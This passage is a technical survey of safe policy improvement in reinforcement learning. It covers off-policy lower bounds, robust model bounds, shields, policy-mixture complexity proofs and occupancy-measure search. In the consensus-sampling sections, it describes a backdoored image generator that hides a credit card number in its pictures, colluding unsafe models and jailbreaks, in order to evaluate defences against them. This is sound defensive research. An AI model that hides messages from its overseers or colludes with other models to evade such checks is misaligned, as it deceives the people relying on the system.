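A run's weight is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the logged one. The transition probabilities cancel, so calculating the weight doesn't require them. Suppose the logged policy runs a machine fast with probability 0.5 at each step and the new one with probability 0.8. A logged run of ten fast steps then has a weight of 1.6^10, or about 110, and a run of ten slow steps has a weight of about 0.0001. The average weighted reward is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's expected reward, but a few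 heavily weighted runs can dominate it.

The method therefore calculates a lower bound as well as an estimate. The strictest version caps the weighted rewards so that no single run can raise the bound much, and it makes no further statistical assumptions. Two other versions, a *t*-test and a bootstrap that resamples the data 2,000 times, need fewer runs but can exceed the stated error rate.

To avoid the problem of multiple tests, Thomas and colleagues use a fifth of the runs to choose one candidate policy and the rest to test it. If the lower bound falls short of the level the user set, the algorithm returns no policy. On Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill, the strictest version found an improved policy after 900 runs. When the algorithm repeated the process and collected new data with each improved policy, the bootstrap version found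 improvements with as few as 50 runs. With an allowed error rate of 5 per cent, it wrongly passed a policy in under 0.6 per cent of cases on Mountain Car, and never in a small grid world or in an advertising problem built from a large company's data.

"Safe" means that the expected reward is above the chosen level, so a policy that earns a little more in most runs but wrecks the machine in one run in a thousand could pass. The operator could instead score each run 1 if nothing went wrong and 0 otherwise, so that the bound applies to the probability of a failure-free run, but this takes more data. Even if the new policy is identical to the logged one and no run fails, the strictest version needs about 8,600 test runs to certify a failure rate of at most 0.1 per cent, compared with 3,000 for the direct calculation.

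### A worst-case bound over plausible models

An operator can also build a model of the system from logs and check how a policy would do if the model were somewhat wrong. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, attach an error bound to each state-action pair. It limits the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true probabilities of the next states. After *N* logged visits to a pair, the bound is

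$$e = \sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{|X||A|\,2^{|X|}}{\delta}},$$

where |X| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true system is within these bounds everywhere.

The two-state queue from the first section shows what this requires. With δ = 0.05, about 1,150 visits to each pair give an error bound of 0.1, so each transition probability could be off by 0.05. In the worst case, the always-fast policy lengthens a short queue with probability 0.30 instead of 0.25 and shortens a long one with probability 0.45 instead of 0.50. As before, the queue starts short and the discount factor is 0.8, so the long state's discounted share of time satisfies ν = 0.8 × (0.30(1 − ν) + 0.55ν). This gives ν = 0.30, which is exactly the safety budget. With fewer visits, the operator couldn't certify the policy, even though the long state's true share is 0.25. With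 50 states instead of two, the same accuracy takes about 8,450 visits to each pair.

Petrik and colleagues use these bounds to improve on a baseline, the policy already in use. They call a new policy safe if its true expected reward is at least the baseline's. The standard test compares the new policy's reward in its worst plausible model with the baseline's reward in its best plausible model. These models can differ, so the test may reject a policy identical to the baseline.

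In one of their examples, the two policies differ only in a state where the model is accurate, and the uncertainty lies in another state where they act alike. Depending on which model is true, the new policy earns −9 or 11 and the baseline earns −10 or 10. The standard test compares −9 with 10 and rejects the new policy, although it earns 1 more than the baseline in both models. The paper's method compares the two policies within the same model and maximises the smallest difference:

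$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\xi}\; \big(\rho(\pi,\xi) - \rho(\pi_B,\xi)\big),$$

where ρ is expected reward, ξ ranges over the plausible models and $\pi_B$ is the baseline. The baseline itself scores zero, so the best policy never scores below zero. Its true reward is therefore at least the baseline's, provided that the true system is among the plausible models. The method can keep the baseline's action in states where the model is poor and change it only where the model is good.

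The problem is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is likely to solve every case. Petrik and colleagues offer an approximation that treats the effects of the baseline's actions as exactly known. This is reasonable when the logs come from the baseline, but it weakens the guarantee if those effects are uncertain. In a grid model of customers' visits to a website, the approximation improved on the baseline even with few samples. A policy optimised for the estimated model without allowing for error could be much worse than the baseline.

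Comparing a new policy with the baseline doesn't show that the baseline is safe. If the baseline overheats a tank once a month, a new policy that overheats it just as often can pass.

### A filter that blocks unsafe actions

A shield is a program that checks each action before the system carries it out. If the action is not on the list of safe actions for the current state, the shield replaces it with one that is. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) explains how to compute such lists from a model that includes the largest disturbances the system might meet. The algorithm starts with all the states that are not forbidden. It removes every state in which no action is certain to keep the system among the remaining states, and repeats this until there are none left to remove. The safe actions in each remaining state are those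 that are certain to keep the system within the final set.

If the model is correct and the system starts inside this set, it never enters a forbidden state, whatever policy proposes the actions, so the policy needs no vetting. The guarantee also covers step-level mixtures, because the list depends on the state and not on which policy proposed the action.

An ordinary shield enforces one fixed safety requirement. But a robot in unfamiliar terrain discovers obstacles as it moves, and each discovery changes the requirement. Corsi and colleagues divide the small area the robot can see into cells and prepare one shield in advance for an obstacle in each cell. With 400 cells there are 2^400 possible arrangements of obstacles, but the program needs only 400 shields. When the robot sees several obstacles, the program keeps only the actions that all the relevant shields allow.

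This can create dead ends. The paper gives an example where two shields each allow an action in a state, but not the same one, so the state is safe under either requirement alone but unsafe under both. The program has to remove that state and any action that might lead to it, then check for new dead ends.

Preparing the shields took between 3 and 19 minutes, depending on how finely the model divided the space. Updating a shield while the robot was moving took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds on average, and was up to five times faster than computing a new one. That may still be too slow, since the simulated robot moved in steps of 0.1 seconds. The shields kept the robot safe in every test, as their construction guarantees, but the robot sometimes got stuck. The guarantee assumes that the obstacles don't move.

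### When a certificate no longer applies

Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantee assumes a stationary environment, in which the probabilities of starting states, transitions and rewards stay the same. A bound from 3,000 past episodes depends on the same assumption. Suppose more jobs begin to arrive at the queue, so that the fast policy now lengthens a short queue with probability 0.35 and shortens a long one with probability 0.40. By the same discounted calculation, the long state's share of time rises from 25 per cent to 35, which is over the budget, even though the policy hasn't changed. This increase can't be detected from the old logs, because they were collected before the arrival rate changed.

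Worst-case methods tolerate some change, but only as much as the engineers allowed for. The error bound of 0.1 allowed each of these probabilities to change by 0.05, and here each has changed by 0.1. A wider bound would have covered the change, but then the fast policy would have failed the test. A shield's guarantee also fails if a gust of wind is stronger than any in its model.

Mixing can invalidate a policy's certificate even if the environment stays the same, because the policy's record covers only the states it reached. Suppose a policy always fails in a certain state but, when run alone, reaches it in only one run in 100,000. The policy has a 97 per cent chance of never reaching that state in 3,000 runs. Now suppose that, in a step-level mixture, another policy leads the system into that state in one run in five, and the flawed policy then chooses the next action. The mixture fails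 in 20 per cent of runs. The corridor in the previous section is an extreme case, since each policy is dangerous only in states it never reaches alone.

A step-level mixture must therefore be certified separately. Testing it in thousands of live runs would defeat the purpose of letting the agent act only through vetted policies, but the offline methods can evaluate it as a new policy. Thomas and colleagues do this when data are scarce. To avoid overfitting, they search only step-level mixtures of the initial policy and a new one, then test the mixture they have chosen. If the logs contain few of the runs that the mixture would produce, the test may fail to certify it.

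### One unsafe policy in a mixture

Vetting can go wrong even when the environment is stable. If each of 20 policies has an independent 5 per cent chance of receiving a false bound, the chance of at least one false bound is 64 per cent.

An episode-level mixture takes on an unsafe policy's risk in proportion to its weight. If a policy fails in 30 per cent of its runs and has a weight of one twentieth, it adds 1.5 percentage points to the mixture's failure rate. But an optimiser doesn't keep the weights equal. Unsafe policies often score better on the objective because they skip precautions, so an optimiser that ignores safety will favour them. In the two-state queue, it would give all the weight to the slow policy, which exceeds the safety budget.

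Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose a way to combine several sources without having to trust every one. They developed it for generative models, which produce text or images in response to a prompt. They are mainly concerned with harm that nobody can find by inspecting the output, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking picture. So the method uses only the probability that each model gives to an output, and doesn't inspect the output for harm.

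The operator has *k* models, assumes that some number *s* of them are safe without knowing which, and sets a maximum number of attempts, *R*. Each attempt has three steps:

1. Pick one of the *k* models at random, with equal probabilities, and draw an output *y* from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each model gives to *y*, and sort these probabilities from smallest to largest.
3. Accept *y* with probability equal to the average of the *s* smallest probabilities divided by the average of all *k*.

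The algorithm returns the first output it accepts. If it rejects all *R*, it abstains, which means that it returns nothing.

Suppose models A and B never give a harmful output and model C gives one 30 per cent of the time. There are two harmless answers, and the operator assumes that two of the three models are safe.

| Output | A | B | C | Plain mixture | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
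| Answer 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9 |
| Answer 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.35 / 0.4 = 0.875 |
| Harmful | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 / 0.1 = 0 |

A plain mixture, which picks a model at random and returns its output, gives the harmful output 10 per cent of the time. Consensus sampling draws it equally often but never accepts it, because the two smallest probabilities the models assign to it are both zero. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, so the algorithm abstains 20 per cent of the time with one attempt and 4 per cent with two.

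The general guarantee follows from the acceptance rule. The chance of drawing *y* in one attempt is the average of all *k* probabilities. Multiplying this by the chance of acceptance leaves the average of the *s* smallest, which cannot be higher than the average over the *s* safe models. Adding up over all harmful outputs and all *R* attempts gives

$$P(\text{harmful}) \le R \times (\text{average risk of the } s \text{ safest models}).$$

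If the two safest of three models each produce harm once in a million outputs, then with four attempts the risk is at most four in a million, however bad the third model is. The bound holds for any definition of harm, so the operator doesn't have to write one down.

The result depends on *s*. If model B had the same probabilities as model C, each attempt would return the harmful output with probability 0.15, little better than the plain mixture's 0.2. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work less well against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) than against a backdoor (a hidden flaw someone planted in one model), because the same jailbreak often works on many models.

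### The need for overlap

Consensus sampling is useful only if the safe models often give similar probabilities to the same outputs. Kalai and colleagues measure the overlap of two models by taking the smaller of their two probabilities for each output and adding these up. For A and B, the overlap is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. With three models of which two are safe, the chance of abstaining is at most

$$\left(1 - \frac{\text{overlap}}{2}\right)^R.$$

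This holds even if the third model, C, always gives the harmful output. An attempt would then fail with probability 0.55, but the algorithm would still never return that output. An overlap of only 0.2 is more of a problem, because it could take 44 attempts to bring the chance of abstaining below 1 per cent, which would also multiply the bound on harm by 44.

Long texts are especially difficult because two good models can phrase the same answer in so many ways that their overlap may shrink exponentially with length. The paper cites earlier experiments by Vyas, Kakade and Barak, who found little overlap even between models trained by the same method. Yes-or-no decisions and chemical formulas are more promising because they leave little room for variation.

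In their main experiment, Kalai and colleagues ran the image generator Janus-Pro-7B on 30 short prompts. Two of the three sources were ordinary copies of the generator. The third hid a made-up 20-digit credit card number in each of its 150 pictures, and a decoder recovered the number from all of them.

| Method | Abstained | Returned a picture with a hidden number |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mixture | 0% | 33% |
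| Consensus, 1 attempt | 37% | 0% |
| Consensus, 2 attempts | 23% | 0% |
| Consensus, 3 attempts | 10% | 0% |
| Consensus, 4 attempts | 0% | 0% |

With only 30 prompts, the true rate of hidden numbers could still be as high as 12 per cent. The test was also easy, as the paper acknowledges. The bad source gave probability one to its own picture and zero to every other, which made its pictures simple to reject. The two ordinary sources had identical probabilities, so their overlap was perfect. In that case the theory predicts abstention rates of about 50, 25, 12.5 and 6 per cent, and the results are consistent with these rates, given the small sample. The experiment confirms that the algorithm behaves as the mathematics predicts, but it provides little evidence about separately trained models.

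### A version that always answers

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), a follow-up that appeared a month later, criticises consensus sampling for abstaining too often and for becoming weaker when unsafe models collude. Colluding models can give very low probabilities to good outputs, which makes the algorithm more likely to reject those outputs.

The proposed replacement, Reliable Consensus Sampling, uses the same draw and acceptance rule but keeps a list of the rejected outputs. If all *R* attempts fail, it enters a "trace phase" instead of abstaining. It takes the rejected outputs that came closest to acceptance, up to *s* of them. For each one, it adds up the probabilities the models gave it, leaving out the *s* lowest. It then returns the output with the largest total.

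The paper tested both methods 8,000 times on probabilities derived from three Qwen language models, with simulated unsafe models.

| Setting | Method | From a safe model | Abstained | From an unsafe model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe minority | Consensus sampling | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% |
| Unsafe minority | Reliable version | 82.9% | 0% | 17.1% |
| Collusion | Consensus sampling | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% |
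| Collusion | Reliable version | 67.9% | 0% | 32.1% |

The figures in the middle two columns come from the paper, and the last column is the remainder. The paper calls the share from safe models the "safe rate" and concludes that the new method is far safer, but this rate counts every abstention as a failure. The reliable version returned an answer from an unsafe model about twice as often as consensus sampling did. Such an answer isn't necessarily harmful, but an operator who would rather have no answer than a harmful one has reason to prefer consensus sampling.

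The new method's risk bound has an extra term equal to the probability of entering the trace phase times the probability that the phase returns something harmful. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* treats this term as negligible because the probability of entering the trace phase shrinks as *R* grows. But the new method enters the trace phase exactly when consensus sampling would abstain, which happened in about three quarters of the paper's own tests.

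In the three-model example with two attempts, consensus sampling never returns the harmful output but abstains 4 per cent of the time. The new method always answers, and 1 per cent of the time it draws the harmful output twice and returns it. If model C always gave the harmful output, the new method would return it about 26 per cent of the time, because the trace phase favours outputs that have a very high probability under at least one model.

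### Single outputs and sequences of actions

Consensus sampling's guarantee covers a single output for one prompt, not a sequence of actions with consequences, and the risk can build up over repeated use. Kalai and colleagues leave open how to extend the method to agents that act repeatedly.

The algorithm can throw away a rejected text because nobody has seen it, and can abstain because returning nothing does no direct harm. But a program that drives a car must act at every step, and even braking can cause a crash.

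Applying the method to each action separately would also bring back the problem with step-level mixtures. Suppose that two base policies always go left in the corridor, two always go right, and the operator assumes that three of the four are safe. This assumption is cautious for whole runs, since all four policies are safe when they run alone. But once the robot has stepped left, only the two left-going policies are safe. If the algorithm then draws a move to the right, it still accepts the move two times out of three, and the robot crashes.

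## Why the best step-level mixture is hard to compute

Suppose an operator has vetted the base policies and knows how the system responds to them. Finding the best step-level mixture is then purely a matter of computation. The operator has to choose weights for *m* base policies, none of them negative and all adding up to 1, that make the expected cost as low as possible:

$$\min_{w}\; J(\pi_w), \qquad \pi_w(a|x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\, \pi_i(a|x).$$

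The best episode-level mixture runs the best base policy every time. But a step-level mixture uses the weights to draw a policy at every step. The state at time *t* depends on *t* draws, so its probability is a sum of products of *t* weights, like the corridor's crash probability of 2*w*(1 − *w*).

When runs have no fixed length, the expected cost includes products of every length, and the total is a ratio of two polynomials in the weights. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) relates the degree of such polynomials to how much of the state a controller can observe. A step-level mixture ignores the state when it draws a base policy, so the degree can be high. The cost may then have several low points, and a search that gradually improves the weights can get stuck in one that isn't the lowest.

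Banijamali and colleagues prove that finding the best step-level mixture is NP-hard. An efficient algorithm that always found it, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, could also be used to efficiently solve a large family of well-known problems. Nobody has found an efficient algorithm for those problems despite decades of trying.

### From a graph to a decision problem

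One of the hard problems in this family is deciding whether a graph has an independent set of at least *j* vertices. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines, called edges, joining some of them. An independent set is a group of vertices with no edge between any two.

The proof turns any graph with *m* vertices into an MDP with *m* + 3 states: a start, one state for each vertex, a costly state and a final state. Each vertex also has one base policy, and all moves are deterministic.

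1. From the start, policy *i* moves to vertex *i*.
2. From vertex *k*, policy *i* moves to the costly state if *i* and *k* are the same vertex or neighbours. Otherwise it moves to the final state.
3. From the costly state, every policy moves to the final state and stays there.

The costly state has a cost of 1 and every other state is free. The agent can be in the costly state only at time 2, so its expected cost is (1 − γ)γ² times the probability of getting there. Only the first two draws matter. Let $A_{ki}$ be 1 if *k* and *i* are the same vertex or neighbours, and 0 otherwise. The expected cost of a step-level mixture is then

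$$J(\pi_w) = (1-\gamma)\,\gamma^2 \sum_{k,i} w_k\, A_{ki}\, w_i.$$

The sum is a quadratic form, a polynomial in which every term contains a product of two weights. Motzkin and Straus showed in 1965 that its minimum is 1/*s*, where *s* is the size of the largest independent set.

A mixture that gives equal weights to *s* independent vertices attains the value 1/*s*, because the agent incurs a penalty only if it draws the same vertex twice, which has probability 1/*s*.

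No mixture does better. Suppose two neighbours both have positive weight, and we shift weight from one to the other. If both draws come from this pair, the agent always incurs the cost, and the probability of this depends only on the pair's total weight, which stays the same. The rest of the sum changes linearly, so in at least one direction the cost doesn't rise, and we can shift that way until one neighbour has no weight left. Repeating this leaves weight only on an independent set. Such a set has at most *s* vertices, so two draws from it coincide with probability at least 1/*s*.

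A mixture with expected cost of at most (1 − γ)γ²/*j* therefore exists exactly when the graph has an independent set of *j* or more vertices. Anyone who could efficiently find the best mixture could also efficiently determine whether the graph has such a set. Banijamali and colleagues note that the proof also works for average cost per step if the agent returns to the start instead of stopping.

### A path with three vertices

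Take a graph with three vertices in a row, a–b–c, and let γ = 0.9. The factor (1 − γ)γ² is then 0.081.

| Weights on a, b and c | Probability of paying | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| All on one policy | 1 | 0.081 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 7/9 | 0.063 |
| 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.0405 |

With equal weights, the agent avoids the cost in only two of the nine equally likely pairs of draws, a then c and c then a. Dropping b, which is a neighbour of both, lowers the probability of incurring the cost to one half. No mixture does better, by the theorem, because the largest independent set is {a, c}.

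The best step-level mixture has half the cost of any base policy, while every episode-level mixture has a cost of 0.081, the same as the base policies. Mixing at every step helps here because the agent incurs a cost if it doesn't switch policies, unlike the robot in the corridor, which crashed if it switched halfway.

### Why a larger choice of policies makes the problem easier

Banijamali and colleagues call their result somewhat surprising because finding the best of all possible policies is easy. On the path, an unrestricted agent could go to vertex a and then use policy c's move, which takes it to the final state at no cost. It can find this plan by working backwards, first choosing the best move at each vertex and then the best first move. A step-level mixture can't follow it because the mixture must use the same weights at the start and at vertex a.

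Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, set out the two problems side by side. To find the best of all policies, one can search directly for the best occupancy measure μ. It must satisfy one equation for each state *y*:

$$\sum_a \mu(y,a) = (1-\gamma)\,p_0(y) + \gamma \sum_{x,a} P(y|x,a)\,\mu(x,a),$$

where $p_0$ is the distribution over starting states. The left side is the share of time the agent spends in *y*, and the right side is the share that comes from starting there or moving there. The cost and all the constraints are linear in μ, so this is a linear program, which standard methods solve efficiently.

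For a step-level mixture, μ(x,a) must also equal the share of time spent in state *x* times $\sum_i w_i \pi_i(a|x)$. The time shares and the weights are both unknown, so this constraint multiplies unknowns together. Programs with such constraints are hard in general, and the proof above shows that this one is hard too.

The best step-level mixture is hard to compute because the mixing probabilities have to be the same in every state. Banijamali and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the fact that the best mixture may need to randomise, while some best unrestricted policy is always deterministic. That can't be the whole explanation, because the best policy in a constrained MDP may also need to randomise. That problem stays easy because the safety budget only adds one more linear constraint.

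In this respect the problem resembles control of a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent sees only part of the state. Vlassis and colleagues studied the extreme case of a "blind" controller, which observes nothing and chooses actions with the same probabilities at every step. This is a step-level mixture of base policies, each of which always takes one fixed action. They proved that finding the best blind controller is NP-hard, so finding the best step-level mixture is NP-hard too. The later proof for mixtures also uses the Motzkin-Straus theorem, but its costs depend only on the state, while theirs depend on both the state and the action.

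### Weights that no fraction can express

Mixing also helps in situations less artificial than the graph in the proof. In a small example based on another construction by Vlassis and colleagues, a machine starts with one of two equally likely faults. Until it is repaired, the first fault gives a penalty of 1 per step and the second a penalty of 2. Policy 1 repairs only the first fault and policy 2 only the second.

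With γ = 0.9, policy 1 alone has an expected cost of 1.05 and policy 2 alone 0.6, because each leaves one of the faults in place forever. A mixture eventually repairs either fault. The best mixture gives policy 1 a weight of about 0.395 and has an expected cost of about 0.265. A controller that could observe which fault was present would repair it immediately, at a cost of 0.15.

The best weight in this example contains the square root of 2, so no fraction equals it. With many faults, deciding whether some mixture meets a target cost can amount to deciding whether a sum of square roots is below a given whole number. Computer scientists suspect that an efficient algorithm for this problem exists, but nobody has proved it.

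Vlassis and colleagues also found an easy special case. If every action is as likely to take the system from one state to another as to take it back, and each state's cost is proportional to the negative of its starting probability, then no mixture does better than always taking the best single action. An operator can find that action by evaluating each one and picking the one with the lowest cost.

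### Searching a grid of weights

NP-hardness concerns the worst case as problems grow. With two or three base policies and a known model, an operator can try many weights and evaluate each mixture by solving a system of linear equations, one per state. This is practical unless there are very many states.

If the weights are multiples of 0.01, there are 101 mixtures of two policies, 5,151 of three, and about 4.3 trillion of ten. A fine grid therefore quickly becomes impractical as policies are added.

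The grid search's error can also be bounded. Suppose costs depend only on the state and lie between 0 and 1. If two mixtures of the same two policies have weights that differ by *d*, their random draws can be matched so that they disagree with probability *d* at each step. Their costs can differ only after the first disagreement, so they differ by at most *d*γ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and grid steps of 0.001, the best weight is at most 0.0005 from a grid point, so the search comes within 0.0045 of the lowest cost after 1,001 evaluations.

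This requires knowing the transition probabilities. Without them, the obvious way to evaluate a grid point is to run that mixture in the real system, but nobody has checked that the mixture is safe.

### Whether a good approximation is also hard

An operator with many base policies might settle for a mixture that is nearly the best. In *Optimizing over a Restricted Policy Class in Markov Decision Processes*, the 2018 preprint of the 2019 paper, Banijamali, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues claimed that approximating the best mixture to arbitrary accuracy is also NP-hard, arguing that this follows automatically from known results about independent sets. The 2019 version leaves out this claim.

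Whether the claim is true depends on how one measures the error. Multiplicative error is the ratio of the mixture's cost to the minimum cost, so an algorithm might guarantee a mixture whose cost is at most twice the minimum. Additive error is the difference between the two costs, usually as a fraction of the range between the lowest and highest possible costs.

The claim holds for multiplicative error. In the graph construction, the minimum cost is inversely proportional to the size of the largest independent set, so an algorithm that always came within a factor of two of the minimum cost would also estimate that size to within a factor of two. The work by Håstad and Zuckerman that the preprint cites shows that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can do this for two or any other constant factor.

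For additive error, the graph construction doesn't support the claim. *A PTAS for the minimization of polynomials of fixed degree* (de Klerk, Laurent and Parrilo, 2006) gives a polynomial-time approximation scheme (PTAS) for minimising polynomials over exactly this set of weights. A PTAS can reach any chosen accuracy, and is efficient as long as that accuracy stays fixed. This one evaluates the polynomial at every set of weights that are multiples of 1/*r* and keeps the best. It applies here because the quantity being minimised in the graph construction is a polynomial of degree two.

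For degree two, the best grid point exceeds the minimum by at most 1/*r* of the range. *An alternative proof of a PTAS for fixed-degree polynomial optimization* (De Klerk, Laurent and Sun, 2013) gives a short proof, restated here in terms of policies. Suppose we draw *r* policies at random from the best mixture and list them. A new mixture that picks an entry from this list at random at each step is on the grid. If its two picks fall on different entries, they behave like two draws from the best mixture. They fall on the same entry with probability 1/*r*, and only then can the new mixture do worse on average. At least one list must be as good as the average list, so the best grid point satisfies the bound.

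A mixture with a small additive error can still have a large relative error. Suppose the largest independent set in a graph has 1,000 vertices, so the lowest probability of reaching the costly state is 0.001. With *r* = 10, a grid mixture uses at most ten policies, so its probability is at least 0.1. A mixture that achieves 0.1 is within a tenth of the range from the minimum, as guaranteed, but its probability is 100 times the minimum. If the costly state represents a crash, the operator is unlikely to consider this mixture nearly optimal.

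Even the additive guarantee takes a lot of computation to achieve at high accuracy. With 100 base policies and *r* = 10, the grid has about 43 trillion points. In *On the complexity of optimization over the standard simplex*, De Klerk, den Hertog and Elabwabi (2005) point out that there is unlikely to be a scheme whose running time also grows only moderately with the required accuracy. Such a scheme could make the error small enough to tell 1/*j* from 1/(*j* + 1), which would reveal the exact size of the largest independent set.

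### Longer runs and the discount factor

In most MDPs, more than two draws matter, so the cost isn't a polynomial of fixed degree and the 2006 theorem doesn't apply directly. The argument about lists still works, although de Klerk and his co-authors don't discuss MDPs. Among *t* picks, the chance that any two fall on the same entry is at most *t*(*t* − 1)/(2*r*). Averaging this over all time steps, with their discounted weights, gives a limit on how far the best grid point can be from the minimum:

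$$\text{additive error} \le \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)^2,$$

again for costs between 0 and 1 that depend only on the state. With γ = 0.5 and ten base policies, coming within 0.1 of the minimum takes *r* = 10 and 92,378 evaluations. With γ = 0.9 it takes *r* = 810 and more than 10^20 evaluations. For any fixed γ, the number of evaluations is still a fixed power of the number of policies, so approximation with additive error is efficient in the technical sense, if not in practice.

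If γ can be arbitrarily close to 1, additive approximation becomes hard as well. In *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011) amplify a small difference between two problems by connecting many copies of a decision problem in series, so that the agent succeeds only if it gets through all of them.

The trick also works for step-level mixtures. For two graphs whose largest independent sets have 100 and 1,000 vertices, the lowest probabilities of incurring the cost are 0.01 and 0.001, which differ by only 0.009. If we connect 500 copies of the construction and replace the costly state with a failure state that the agent can never leave and that costs 1 per step, the best mixture fails with probability 0.993 for the first graph and 0.394 for the second. With γ = 0.9999, discounting barely reduces these figures, so even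 a rough additive approximation would distinguish the two graphs. Nobody expects an efficient algorithm to distinguish such graphs in general.

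## Finding a better policy from occupancy measures alone

Banijamali and colleagues avoid the hard problem by searching a different set of policies. They take a weighted sum of the base policies' occupancy measures and turn it into a policy, whereas a step-level mixture averages the base policies' action probabilities. The weights add up to 1, but some may be negative. Finding the weights whose policy has the lowest cost is still difficult, but a computer can efficiently minimise a close substitute for that cost.

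### Signed weights

With *m* base policies and weights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_m$, the signed occupancy mixture is

$$\xi_\theta(x,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \theta_i\, \mu_i(x,a), \qquad \sum_i \theta_i = 1, \qquad \|\theta\|_2 \le R.$$

The last condition limits the square root of the sum of the squared weights to a number *R* that the operator chooses, so the weights can't grow indefinitely.

No policy can spend a negative share of its time anywhere, so if the sum contains negative entries, it is not an occupancy measure. The method replaces these entries with zero, which is called clipping, and rescales the rest within each state:

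$$\pi_\theta(a|x) = \frac{\max(\xi_\theta(x,a),\,0)}{\sum_{a'} \max(\xi_\theta(x,a'),\,0)}.$$

If a state has no positive entry, the policy chooses each action there with equal probability. If the sum has no negative entries, it is the occupancy measure of the resulting policy. Giving one base policy a weight of 1 and the others 0 returns that base policy, so the search includes every base policy.

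### Where the improvement comes from

If none of the weights are negative, the combined policy's cost is a weighted average of the base policies' costs, as in an episode-level mixture. Improving on the base policy with the lowest cost therefore requires at least one negative weight.

Suppose two base policies have costs of 10 and 12. Weighting their occupancy measures by 2 and −1 gives a cost of 2 × 10 − 12 = 8, provided that no entry of the combined measure is negative. This requires the first policy to visit each state-action pair at least half as often as the second does. The weights extrapolate from the two policies, since moving from the second to the first lowers the cost by 2, and continuing the same distance in that direction lowers it by another 2.

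In the two-state queue from the first section, the always-slow and always-fast policies never take the same action, so they have no state-action pair in common. With a weight of 2 on always-slow and −1 on always-fast, every fast entry is negative, and clipping returns the always-slow policy. Similarly, Banijamali and colleagues say of their own queueing example that if one policy keeps the queue long and another keeps it short, combining their occupancy measures produces mostly policies similar to one or the other.

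In the next example, the two controllers overlap. Controller A runs the machine fast 40 per cent of the time and controller B 60 per cent, whatever the queue length. The discount factor is still 0.8.

| State and action | A | B | 2A − B | 3A − 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, slow | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Short, fast | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.09 | −0.06 |
| Long, slow | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
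| Long, fast | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Weighted cost | 7.4 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 7.0 |

The combination 2A − B has no negative entries, so a policy can achieve its cost of 7.2. That policy runs fast 16 per cent of the time when the queue is short and 24 per cent when it is long, although neither controller varies its speed with the queue. It also costs less than any step-level mixture of the two controllers, since such a mixture runs fast at least 40 per cent of the time and so costs at least 7.4.

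The combination 3A − 2B extrapolates so far that one entry becomes negative, so the weighted cost of 7.0 is no longer the cost of the policy. Clipping that entry to zero gives a controller that always runs slow when the queue is short and runs fast 12 per cent of the time when the queue is long, at a cost of about 7.06.

Very similar base policies can produce nearly the same improvement, but only with much larger weights. If the controllers ran fast 49 and 51 per cent of the time, their costs would be 7.49 and 7.51. Weights of about 21.3 and −20.3 would reduce the cost to 7.08 without making any entry of the combined occupancy measure negative. These weights also multiply any error in the estimated occupancy measures, which is one reason to keep *R* small.

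### A cost that is easier to minimise

To calculate a clipped policy's true cost, a computer would have to work out how often that policy visits each state, and repeat this for every set of weights it tried. Banijamali and colleagues minimise a simpler function instead, known as a surrogate:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_i \theta_i J_i + H \sum_{x,a} \big|\min(\xi_\theta(x,a),\,0)\big|,$$

where $J_i$ is the cost of base policy *i*. The first part is the weighted cost. The second adds up the sizes of all the negative entries and multiplies the total by a penalty *H*. The surrogate is convex, which means that it has no separate low points where a search could get stuck.

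With weights of 1 + *t* on A and −*t* on B, the weighted cost in the queue is 7.4 − 0.2*t*, which falls as *t* grows. The entry for running fast with a short queue is 0.24 − 0.15*t*, which reaches zero at *t* = 1.6 and is negative beyond it. Past that point, each further unit of *t* lowers the weighted cost by 0.2 but adds at least 0.15*H* in penalties. For any *H* above 4/3, the surrogate is lowest at *t* = 1.6, where the weights are 2.6 and −1.6 and the true cost is 7.08.

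A weaker penalty happens to do better in this example. With *H* = 1.2, the lowest point is at weights of 4.2 and −3.2, where clipping removes all the fast running and leaves the always-slow policy. That is the best possible policy for this queue, with a cost of 7. But the weighted cost at that point is 6.76, which no policy can achieve, and in general clipping is not guaranteed to improve a policy.

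### The search, step by step

The operator supplies the base policies, the limit *R*, the penalty *H*, a number of rounds *T* and a step size for each round. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Compute or estimate each base policy's occupancy measure and cost.
2. Set all the weights to zero.
3. Pick a base policy at random and draw one state-action pair (*x*, *a*) from its occupancy measure.
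4. Estimate the slope of the surrogate for each weight from this single pair.
5. Move the weights a small step downhill, then replace them with the nearest weights that add up to 1 and respect the limit *R*. This replacement is called projection.
6. After *T* rounds of steps 3 to 5, average the weights from all the rounds and turn the average into a policy by clipping and rescaling.

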